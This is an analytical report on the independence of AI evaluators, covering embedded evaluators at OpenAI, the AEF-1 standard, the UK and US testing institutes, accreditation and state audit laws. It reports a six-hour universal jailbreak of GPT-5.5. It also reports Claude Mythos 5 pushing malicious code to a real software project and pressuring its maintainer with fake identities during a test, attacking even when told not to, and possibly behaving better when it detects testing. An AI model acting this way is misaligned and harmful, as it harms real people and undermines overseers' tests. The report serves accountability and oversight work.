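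There is a good case for a rule like this, because employees can misunderstand events outside their own team and an evaluator should not publish office gossip as fact. Formal confirmation also makes OpenAI responsible for the statement's accuracy. But the rule gives the company time to learn what an evaluator has heard and control how it describes the event. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes the rule safer than a simple ban, though a reader may still be unable to tell whether the engineer was right.

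Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a service that helps a developer improve its training calls for different treatment from an assessment meant to hold that developer to account.

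In its defence, OpenAI said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. Starting with narrow projects could reveal practical problems before OpenAI gives outsiders wider access to its secrets.

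These are good reasons for a limited pilot, but such a pilot is not employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators the same access as internal staff who do comparable work, and explaining any refusal. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Six weeks of selected access is a small start by comparison. The follow-up with Transluce planned for 2027 will be a fair test of OpenAI's promise to expand that access.

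### The dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on conversations worried critics partly because OpenAI had recently fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

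The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to the Associated Press, he said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

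Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over the dismissals without seeing the communications and the rules that applied to them. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule more harshly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Both sides have an interest in how the public understands the dismissals.

The case could make other employees more cautious whichever account is right. An engineer who does not know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to answer evaluators' questions briefly. An evaluator could then receive every document it requested and still miss a problem that staff know about but nobody has written down. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty with clear written rules on what employees may tell evaluators and a way to get quick answers in unclear cases.

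The dismissed researchers also said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. When the company announced the pilot in November, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The pilot's terms support his view that the access is narrower than Altman promised, but they do not show why OpenAI dismissed him.

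### The evaluators' own conditions

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, gives a fuller account of what evaluators would like from these agreements. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and leaders of organisations that might become embedded evaluators, such as Transluce's chief executive. These leaders had relevant experience, but some of their organisations also stood to benefit if developers embedded more evaluators.

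The signatories set five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and allow them to disagree publicly with one another and with the company. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be protected from retaliation, and their funding should continue after an unflattering report. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work, except where this would expose data belonging to customers or other third parties.

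The letter would permit redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. Under Transluce's broader agreement, OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public at first, so the reason for a redaction matters more than whether the material was already public.

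The letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who speak to them. The signatories want candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but the right to hold them may be of little use if employees fear the consequences. The dismissals at OpenAI three weeks after the letter appeared made this omission more pressing.

European rules could eventually make some kinds of access more standard. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It calls for "appropriate" access but leaves considerable uncertainty about what that means. Researchers have proposed describing access on a three-level scale:

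| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers | Minimal |
| 2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also gets partial access to how the model works | Substantial |
| 3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings | Comprehensive |

If a system card gave the evaluator's level of access, and not just the phrase "third-party evaluation", readers could see whether an evaluator that found no danger had examined the model closely or only sent it questions. But the scale measures access rather than independence. An evaluator at the third level could still depend on the developer for money and have most of its evidence redacted.

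### AEF-1 and its critics

The open letter gives AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. AEF-1 includes a checklist evaluators can use to report the conditions they worked under. Transluce plans to use it to document its OpenAI pilot, and the Forum also cites METR and SecureBio as early adopters.

AEF-1 treats control over an evaluator more strictly than other conflicts of interest. The company being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts relevant to the work, including shares in the company or its competitors. Disclosure lets a person with a conflict continue working, whereas recusal requires them to step aside from some or all of the work.

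Bak-Coleman first criticized the Forum itself, in a November essay on its members' ties to the AI industry. People involved in the Forum's work then pointed him to AEF-1 as evidence of their safeguards. He responded in December with a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), in which he argues that the standard overlooks several familiar conflicts of interest and makes little use of existing research on them.

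His clearest example is the AEF-1 checklist's question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR answered no to the checklist question, even though one team member had discussed a job with the company. METR disclosed those discussions elsewhere in the report, but an evaluator that followed only the checklist could have kept them private.

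A longer disclosure period would close most of this gap with few drawbacks. A ban of the same length would be harder to justify because it would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Evaluators could instead disclose jobs from the past four years and recuse people with a current job offer.

Bak-Coleman's second objection concerns competitors. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a developer's competitor owns shares in it, but does not expressly prevent the competitor from controlling it. He gives the example of Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the shares. But an investor that competes with OpenAI could benefit from a harsh report or from confidential information, so disclosure alone might not reassure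 OpenAI or the public.

When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they let experts with relevant commercial ties join the discussion but not vote on recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly let someone with a conflict explain a technical result but leave the final judgement to colleagues.

Family ties can be harder to define. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the AI company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the founder a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

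AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so an evaluator should report a relevant tie even if no checklist question mentions it. No checklist can list every relationship, but the general rule leaves evaluators to decide which of their own ties are relevant. Specific questions about close relatives, recent jobs and pending offers would leave less to their judgement.

Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR can refuse all money from developers and still receive a donation from someone who owns shares in one. The donor may never try to influence a report, but readers cannot account for an interest they don't know about. An evaluator may not know what its donors own either, so a disclosure rule would work only if large donors had to declare their holdings.

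His objection about future access is the hardest to answer, because no disclosure rule can guarantee that an evaluator will be invited back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes fixing access rights and legal protections in advance and making assessments continuous, which could reduce this pressure on evaluators. A long agreement would help most if the developer could not end it because of an unfavourable finding.

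## Do government testing institutes remove the conflict?

Britain and the United States run the best-known government testing institutes. Such institutes get their money from taxpayers, so they don't need fees from AI developers or donations from people who might own shares in those developers. But they still need developers to give them access to unreleased models, and their governments have their own interests in the AI industry.

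### How the two institutes work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. By October 2026, the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic's planned investment in its evaluation partnership with Accenture averages at least 20 times CAISI's annual funding per year.

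Both institutes depend on developers to provide unreleased models voluntarily. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the approach it was piloting in 2024. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including time to write the report. If a result was worrying, human experts ran deeper tests, which could take several weeks. AISI can switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product.

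CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026. They cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

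| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| Publication | Test results, research and incident reports | Had stopped publishing its research by November 2026 |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Legal power to delay a release | None | None |

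American policy has moved towards more testing without making it compulsory. Under a 2026 executive order, the government asks developers to share previews of powerful models with it before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the White House publishes the framework, outsiders cannot check whether a developer has followed it.

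The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses.

### What a public tester adds

AISI argues that a state evaluator can use national security information to design its tests. Suppose a model gives good advice on one step of making a biological weapon. That advice matters much more if real attackers have failed at the step than if they can already do it, and an intelligence agency may know which is true. A private evaluator would have to guess, and could spend a month testing the wrong step.

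Secret knowledge also makes a result harder to check. If AISI reported that a model gave no meaningful help with a weapon but could not say which steps it had tested, readers would have to trust the institute, much as they have to trust METR when a developer redacts METR's evidence.

Developers may also find it harder to punish a government institute. Few people will notice if a company stops inviting a small nonprofit to test its models, but shutting out a government institute could anger ministers who write the rules it must follow and buy its products. This gives AISI and CAISI some bargaining power that their legal position does not give them.

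### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards nobody rechecked

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the limits of that bargaining power. AISI had found that the model was the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI released a version to the public anyway and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

AISI tested the safeguards too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

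Blocking the known jailbreaks does not show how long an expert would need to find a new one. If OpenAI's changes had made the next jailbreak take ten times as long to find, an expert would still have needed only about 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. AISI could have measured the time needed by looking for new jailbreaks in the final version.

AISI's work was still useful, because it exposed a serious flaw and OpenAI responded. Transformer accepts that the new safeguards may have been strong, and that OpenAI could also monitor requests and ban suspicious accounts. It objects that OpenAI alone decided whether this was enough, since a developer has no duty to act on what a government tester finds.

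If the law let an institute delay every release, a staff shortage could hold up safer models as well as dangerous ones, and a government could use delays to punish a company it disliked. A narrower power would apply only when the institute had found a serious flaw and had not yet tested the fix. Based on AISI's 2024 timings, a standard retest would take one to two weeks.

### AISI's report on Claude Mythos 5

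AISI has also published findings that embarrassed a developer. In July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

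In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI followed this with a deeper study in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation to find out whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They gave it up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

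Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. Mythos 5 stood out for how often it gave invalid reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. These results are awkward for any developer that judges a model's character partly by asking it questions, because good answers may reveal little about what the model will do during a long, difficult task.

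Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. It also notes that AISI had enabled internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often realise someone is testing them. Järviniemi and colleagues thought such awareness might partly explain the good results of Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5. A developer reviewing its own model would have an obvious reason to prefer the training explanation.

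AISI also had an interest in this case, since blaming the model would draw attention away from its own mistakes. By its own account, it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, and set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. AISI handled this fairly well by publishing the mistakes itself and sharing the transcripts with METR for independent review.

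The October study is better evidence of AISI's independence than the incident report. AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because it had to alert GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the people its agents had contacted. But it could have stopped after that first report. AISI had also kept its access. By October it was testing newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI with their hacking safeguards off, and could read their full chains of thought.

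### When the government has a stake in the result

A government can want a favourable result even if no company asks for one. AISI's parent department also promotes Britain's technology industry, and in 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. Early access to a powerful model is also valuable to a state. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried that they were at a disadvantage when Anthropic limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to American organisations and AISI. A British official who wanted to keep such access would have a reason to avoid angering Anthropic. AISI's October study suggests that such pressure did not prevail in that case.

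The American government's own interests conflict. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still lacked access weeks after the model's release, according to IFP, a think tank. Readers might therefore suspect CAISI of taking the Pentagon's side if it published a harsh report on an Anthropic model, or of protecting a tool that American spies depend on if it published a mild one.

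CAISI's official role adds to the difficulty. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) recast the former AI Safety Institute as a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" center. On its page *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. CAISI therefore has to help the companies whose products it judges. Companies have supported it in return, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase its funding. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent public tester, but it would have less reason to support one that could block its releases.

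The center's independence from politicians is also in doubt. The director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

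Critics quoted in that story fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others expect that closer ties to the president will give the center more influence and perhaps more money. Neither news story identifies a finding that anyone changed. But CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether findings have been softened.

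The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) recommends that the center carry out the administration's AI priorities and be protected from political turnover. These aims are compatible while the center is setting up secure testing facilities, but they conflict when an accurate result undermines one of the priorities.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

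Tests of foreign models are a good place to look for national bias, because the government has an interest in the result and the foreign company has no influence over the tester. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations "as appropriate". The commerce secretary had already asked CAISI to investigate "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, in a statement quoted in *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*.

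In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

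Much of this is easier to check than a test of an unreleased American model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission and other researchers can repeat the public benchmarks. DeepSeek has since acknowledged a gap in ability, saying when it released V4 in April 2026 that the model was three to six months behind the leading models. A company has little reason to understate its own product, so this supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek trails, but not the size of the gap CAISI reported.

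The choice of tests is more open to criticism. CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives but included no similar test for the American government's. A Chinese institute could test only for American government narratives and accurately report that American models did worse. The commerce secretary also presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, which gave readers a reason to doubt even the sound parts.

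Selective publication could mislead readers more than a biased test. Suppose an American institute tests ten American and ten Chinese models, and three from each country fail. If it publishes every Chinese result but withholds the American ones, readers will learn of three Chinese failures and no American ones, even though every test was fair. CAISI did publish American scores beside DeepSeek's, but only as a comparison. It could better show its impartiality by running the same safety tests on both countries' models and publishing all the results on the same schedule. Britain's AISI could then repeat a random sample of the tests, although some sceptics would prefer a neutral country because Britain is an American ally.

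### When government is the right tester

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* considers four options for developing an evaluation: a government can do it itself, work with a contractor, fund a third party through grants or leave the work to AI companies. To divide the work, the paper proposes nine criteria and a two-step process that first identifies the organisations capable of developing a particular test and then determines which of them are suitable.

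Testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, which rules out nearly everyone outside government. The state would still have its own interests, but no less conflicted organisation could do the job. Many organisations can write a good programming benchmark, so conflicts of interest would matter more in choosing among them. A government that wanted its own companies to win would be a poor choice to rank American and Chinese programming assistants, and grants to universities in several countries might work better.

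The paper also notes that developing a test and running it can't always be clearly separated. When they can, a government could write a secret weapons test for a contractor to run, or an independent evaluator could write a test for AISI to run on an unreleased model. Each organisation would then have less control over the result, but both would still need the developer to provide the model.

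## What would accredited evaluators change?

A government that cannot test every model itself can approve private evaluators to do it, much as governments approve laboratories that test drinking water and firms that audit company accounts. Accreditation is formal confirmation by a higher body that an evaluator is competent and impartial. In 2026, California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on outside AI evaluators, while members of Congress, the White House and the European Commission worked on their own rules. Most of these laws and proposals deal with who may evaluate a model, and several let the developer choose its evaluator.

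### How accreditation works

Where accreditation is well established, a standards body writes down what a competent evaluator has to do. An accreditation body then checks evaluators against that standard by reading their procedures, examining past work and watching their staff. Evaluators that pass can test products for clients. The accreditation body rechecks them periodically, and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation if their work has got worse.

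Nobody has yet built this whole chain for AI. Kalkar and colleagues describe how it could develop around independent verification organizations (IVOs), evaluators that a state licenses or designates to check AI systems. A government agency or an independent nonprofit would approve each IVO for particular kinds of work, so an IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors for schools would need separate approval to assess a model's hacking ability. The approving body would then inspect some finished evaluations, chosen at random, because a mistake would have serious consequences, or because of credible complaints. An IVO whose evidence did not support its conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its status.

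The approving body would also receive the full report of every evaluation, including the confidential parts. This would make evaluator shopping harder, because if a developer privately tried four evaluators and published only the one favourable report, the approving body would still have the other three.

Existing international standards cover parts of the evaluation and certification process. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories of all kinds to be impartial, employ competent staff, use suitable methods and estimate the uncertainty in their results. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to firms that certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for developing or using AI. A firm could meet that standard and correctly certify that a developer has a procedure for assessing biological risks without testing the developer's model. A buyer who sees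 an ISO certificate therefore needs to know whether it covers a test of the model or a review of the company's policies and procedures.

### Skilled evaluators and valid methods

Laboratories often show their competence through proficiency testing. A provider sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them what it contains, then compares their answers with a reference value. A common measure is the z-score, z = (x − X)/σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread expected among competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more, or −3 or less, is a failure.

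Suppose a provider gives 20 AI evaluators the same model and the same hacking tasks. Competent teams get the model to solve about 60% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. An evaluator that reports 45% has a z-score of −3. Its elicitation is probably poor, and it would likely underestimate other dangerous models too.

A version of this proficiency test already exists for hidden flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams identified the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, did not. The results reflected access as well as skill, so a fair proficiency test would have to give evaluators the access they get in their ordinary work.

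Evaluators may also do better in a proficiency test than in paid work, because in a test they have no client to please. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest hiding some tests among routine assignments. This is feasible for a laboratory that receives thousands of similar samples, but it would be much harder in AI, where a developer would have to agree to pass off a doctored model as a real one.

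Even a skilled evaluator learns little from a bad method. Trained forensic examiners matched bite marks to suspects' teeth for decades before a 2016 review by the US president's science advisers found that the method was far from meeting scientific standards for validity. The UK AI Security Institute's study of Claude Mythos 5 suggested that asking an AI model whether an attack would be harmful may be a similarly weak method. An accredited evaluator could ask such questions flawlessly, get reassuring answers every time and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. If dangerous models pass a test as often as safe ones, a pass carries no information, even if more accredited evaluators repeat the test.

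The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Kalkar and colleagues propose that research bodies study which methods work, for which questions and under what conditions. IVOs would have to disclose when no reliable method exists, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a proper finding. Developers would then gain less by withholding information, because missing evidence could not lead to a pass. Accrediting evaluators before this research is done could lead readers to trust weak tests more because of the evaluators' official status.

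### American auditors after Enron

The best-studied example of a body that oversees private evaluators was created in response to an accounting scandal. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Accounting firms then largely regulated themselves by reviewing one another's work.

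In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the board before it can audit companies that sell shares to the American public. The board sets auditing standards and can fine or bar firms. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

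The Act also forbids auditors to sell their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping, financial information system design and internal audits. Otherwise, an auditor that had built a client's accounting system would be checking its own work. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, under which IVOs could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This would stop a firm that helps a developer debug its training from certifying the resulting model. It might not cover Accenture, because much of Accenture's Claude business is helping other companies adopt the product. A rule for AI evaluators would need to cover income that depends on the developer's success as well as income from the developer itself.

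Several studies suggest that the new system improved audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The board could inspect some of these auditors, but foreign governments blocked it from inspecting others. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences did not exist before inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once the oversight began, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

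Lamoreaux's comparison is useful because the companies in both groups had American listings and were subject to the Act, so its other reforms cannot easily explain the difference. Countries that refused inspectors may still have differed from the rest in other ways, and both studies measured quality indirectly. Inspections have not made audits reliably good. The board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so these rates are probably higher than the rate for all audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be right.

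Companies still pay their own auditors under this system, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now chooses the auditor. The American evidence suggests that oversight can improve an evaluator's work even when the client pays. But under the ordinary system in Gujarat, certified auditors often filed false readings. One plausible reason is that the American board regularly re-examines finished audits and punishes bad ones, though the two settings differ in so many other ways that this remains a guess.

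If the guess is right, AI evaluators will need to be inspected as well as certified. Inspectors would need good records, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time they arrive. They could check a saved transcript of a hacking test, but they could not rerun the test without the original version of the model.

Evaluators can also cheat on inspections. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after some of its staff, including former employees of the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and revised the working papers for them. The lists helped KPMG much as seeing a benchmark's questions in advance can help an AI developer.

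### Who must be evaluated under the new rules

The American and European arrangements differ most in whether anybody has to have an evaluation. A dash marks an unknown term.

| Law, bill or agreement | Who must have an evaluation | Who approves evaluators | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody | Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Whoever wants an evaluation |
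| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody, but certain AI auditors must register from 2029 | Nobody; the same agency keeps a register | Whoever hires the auditor |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five evaluators | — |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Developer |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Frontier developers, twice a year | Mainly CAISI | — |
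| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce | — |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with the highest-risk models, with exceptions | Nobody yet; the EU's AI Office is developing a scoring system | Developer |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signatories | Nobody | Developer |

Illinois is the only American state in the table that requires an audit, but it has no system for approving auditors. California is building a system for approving evaluators but does not require anyone to use them. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

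### California and Connecticut

The final text of California's IVO law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to write application rules, approval criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The agency does not have to approve any IVOs by then. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. It must also decide how to respond to misleading applications, conflicts that impair independence, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

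An IVO can take money from the company it assesses if the fee is a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result. This prevents the most direct way of paying for a favourable finding, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again the next year.

The law states explicitly that nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or use an AI system in California. Each IVO must submit an annual report on its methods, its application details and any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence, but it does not have to tell the state about every evaluation it performs. The annual reports would therefore not necessarily reveal that a developer had tried several IVOs and published only the best result.

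CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier version of the law, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. The presumption would probably have led more developers to hire evaluators. It would also have made a lenient evaluator very valuable to them, because a certificate could have helped defeat a lawsuit over a death or a large financial loss.

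Connecticut has kept a milder incentive. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass a voluntary check in its pilot can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five evaluators, and a public policy institute must then evaluate the pilot and recommend what to do next (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A small trial with a planned evaluation is a sensible way to start in a field with so little evidence, although companies that volunteer may be more careful than others.

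California's second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), regulates auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From 2029 they must register before selling such audits. An auditor has to submit details such as its certifications, services and operating procedure, but it does not have to pass a test of competence. Registration is therefore much weaker than accreditation, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse the auditors on its list.

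The independence rules in AB 1405 are stricter. Auditors may not check their own work or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. People cannot negotiate for a job with a company while working on its audit, and for 12 months after leaving a company they cannot audit work for which they had significant responsibility there. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but legislators removed that rule. An auditor could therefore write a favorable report and begin negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

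AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for at least ten years, which would allow later inspection. The state can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. But the law does not create routine inspections like the PCAOB's, so a misleading audit could go unnoticed unless somebody complained.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The rule covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the Act does not require the auditor to be accredited.

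The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act does not define the term. Accenture could probably audit Anthropic despite their joint business if the term covers only holdings such as shares, but probably not if it also covers revenue from helping other companies adopt Claude.

The auditor has a legal right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR and the embedded evaluators have no such right under their voluntary agreements. The developer can still require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

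The audit's main limitation is that a developer with a lax framework could pass. The Act requires each developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied. Suppose one developer promises new safeguards when a model can complete 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, another sets its threshold at 80%, and both have models that complete 50%. If both released their models without the new safeguards, the first would fail the audit, while the second would still comply with its framework.

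The audit could also cover the wording of risk reports. Auditors must check compliance with the section of the Act that forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor might therefore have to consider whether a phrase such as "not yet by a factor of 2" misled the public about an estimate just below two. No court has yet ruled on how far that duty extends.

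Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted report, so they may not see the evidence they need to judge whether the redactions were justified.

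Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. For any developer large enough for the audit rule to apply, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The damage to a developer's reputation from a critical audit is likely to matter more, as long as the criticism isn't redacted.

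### The federal proposals

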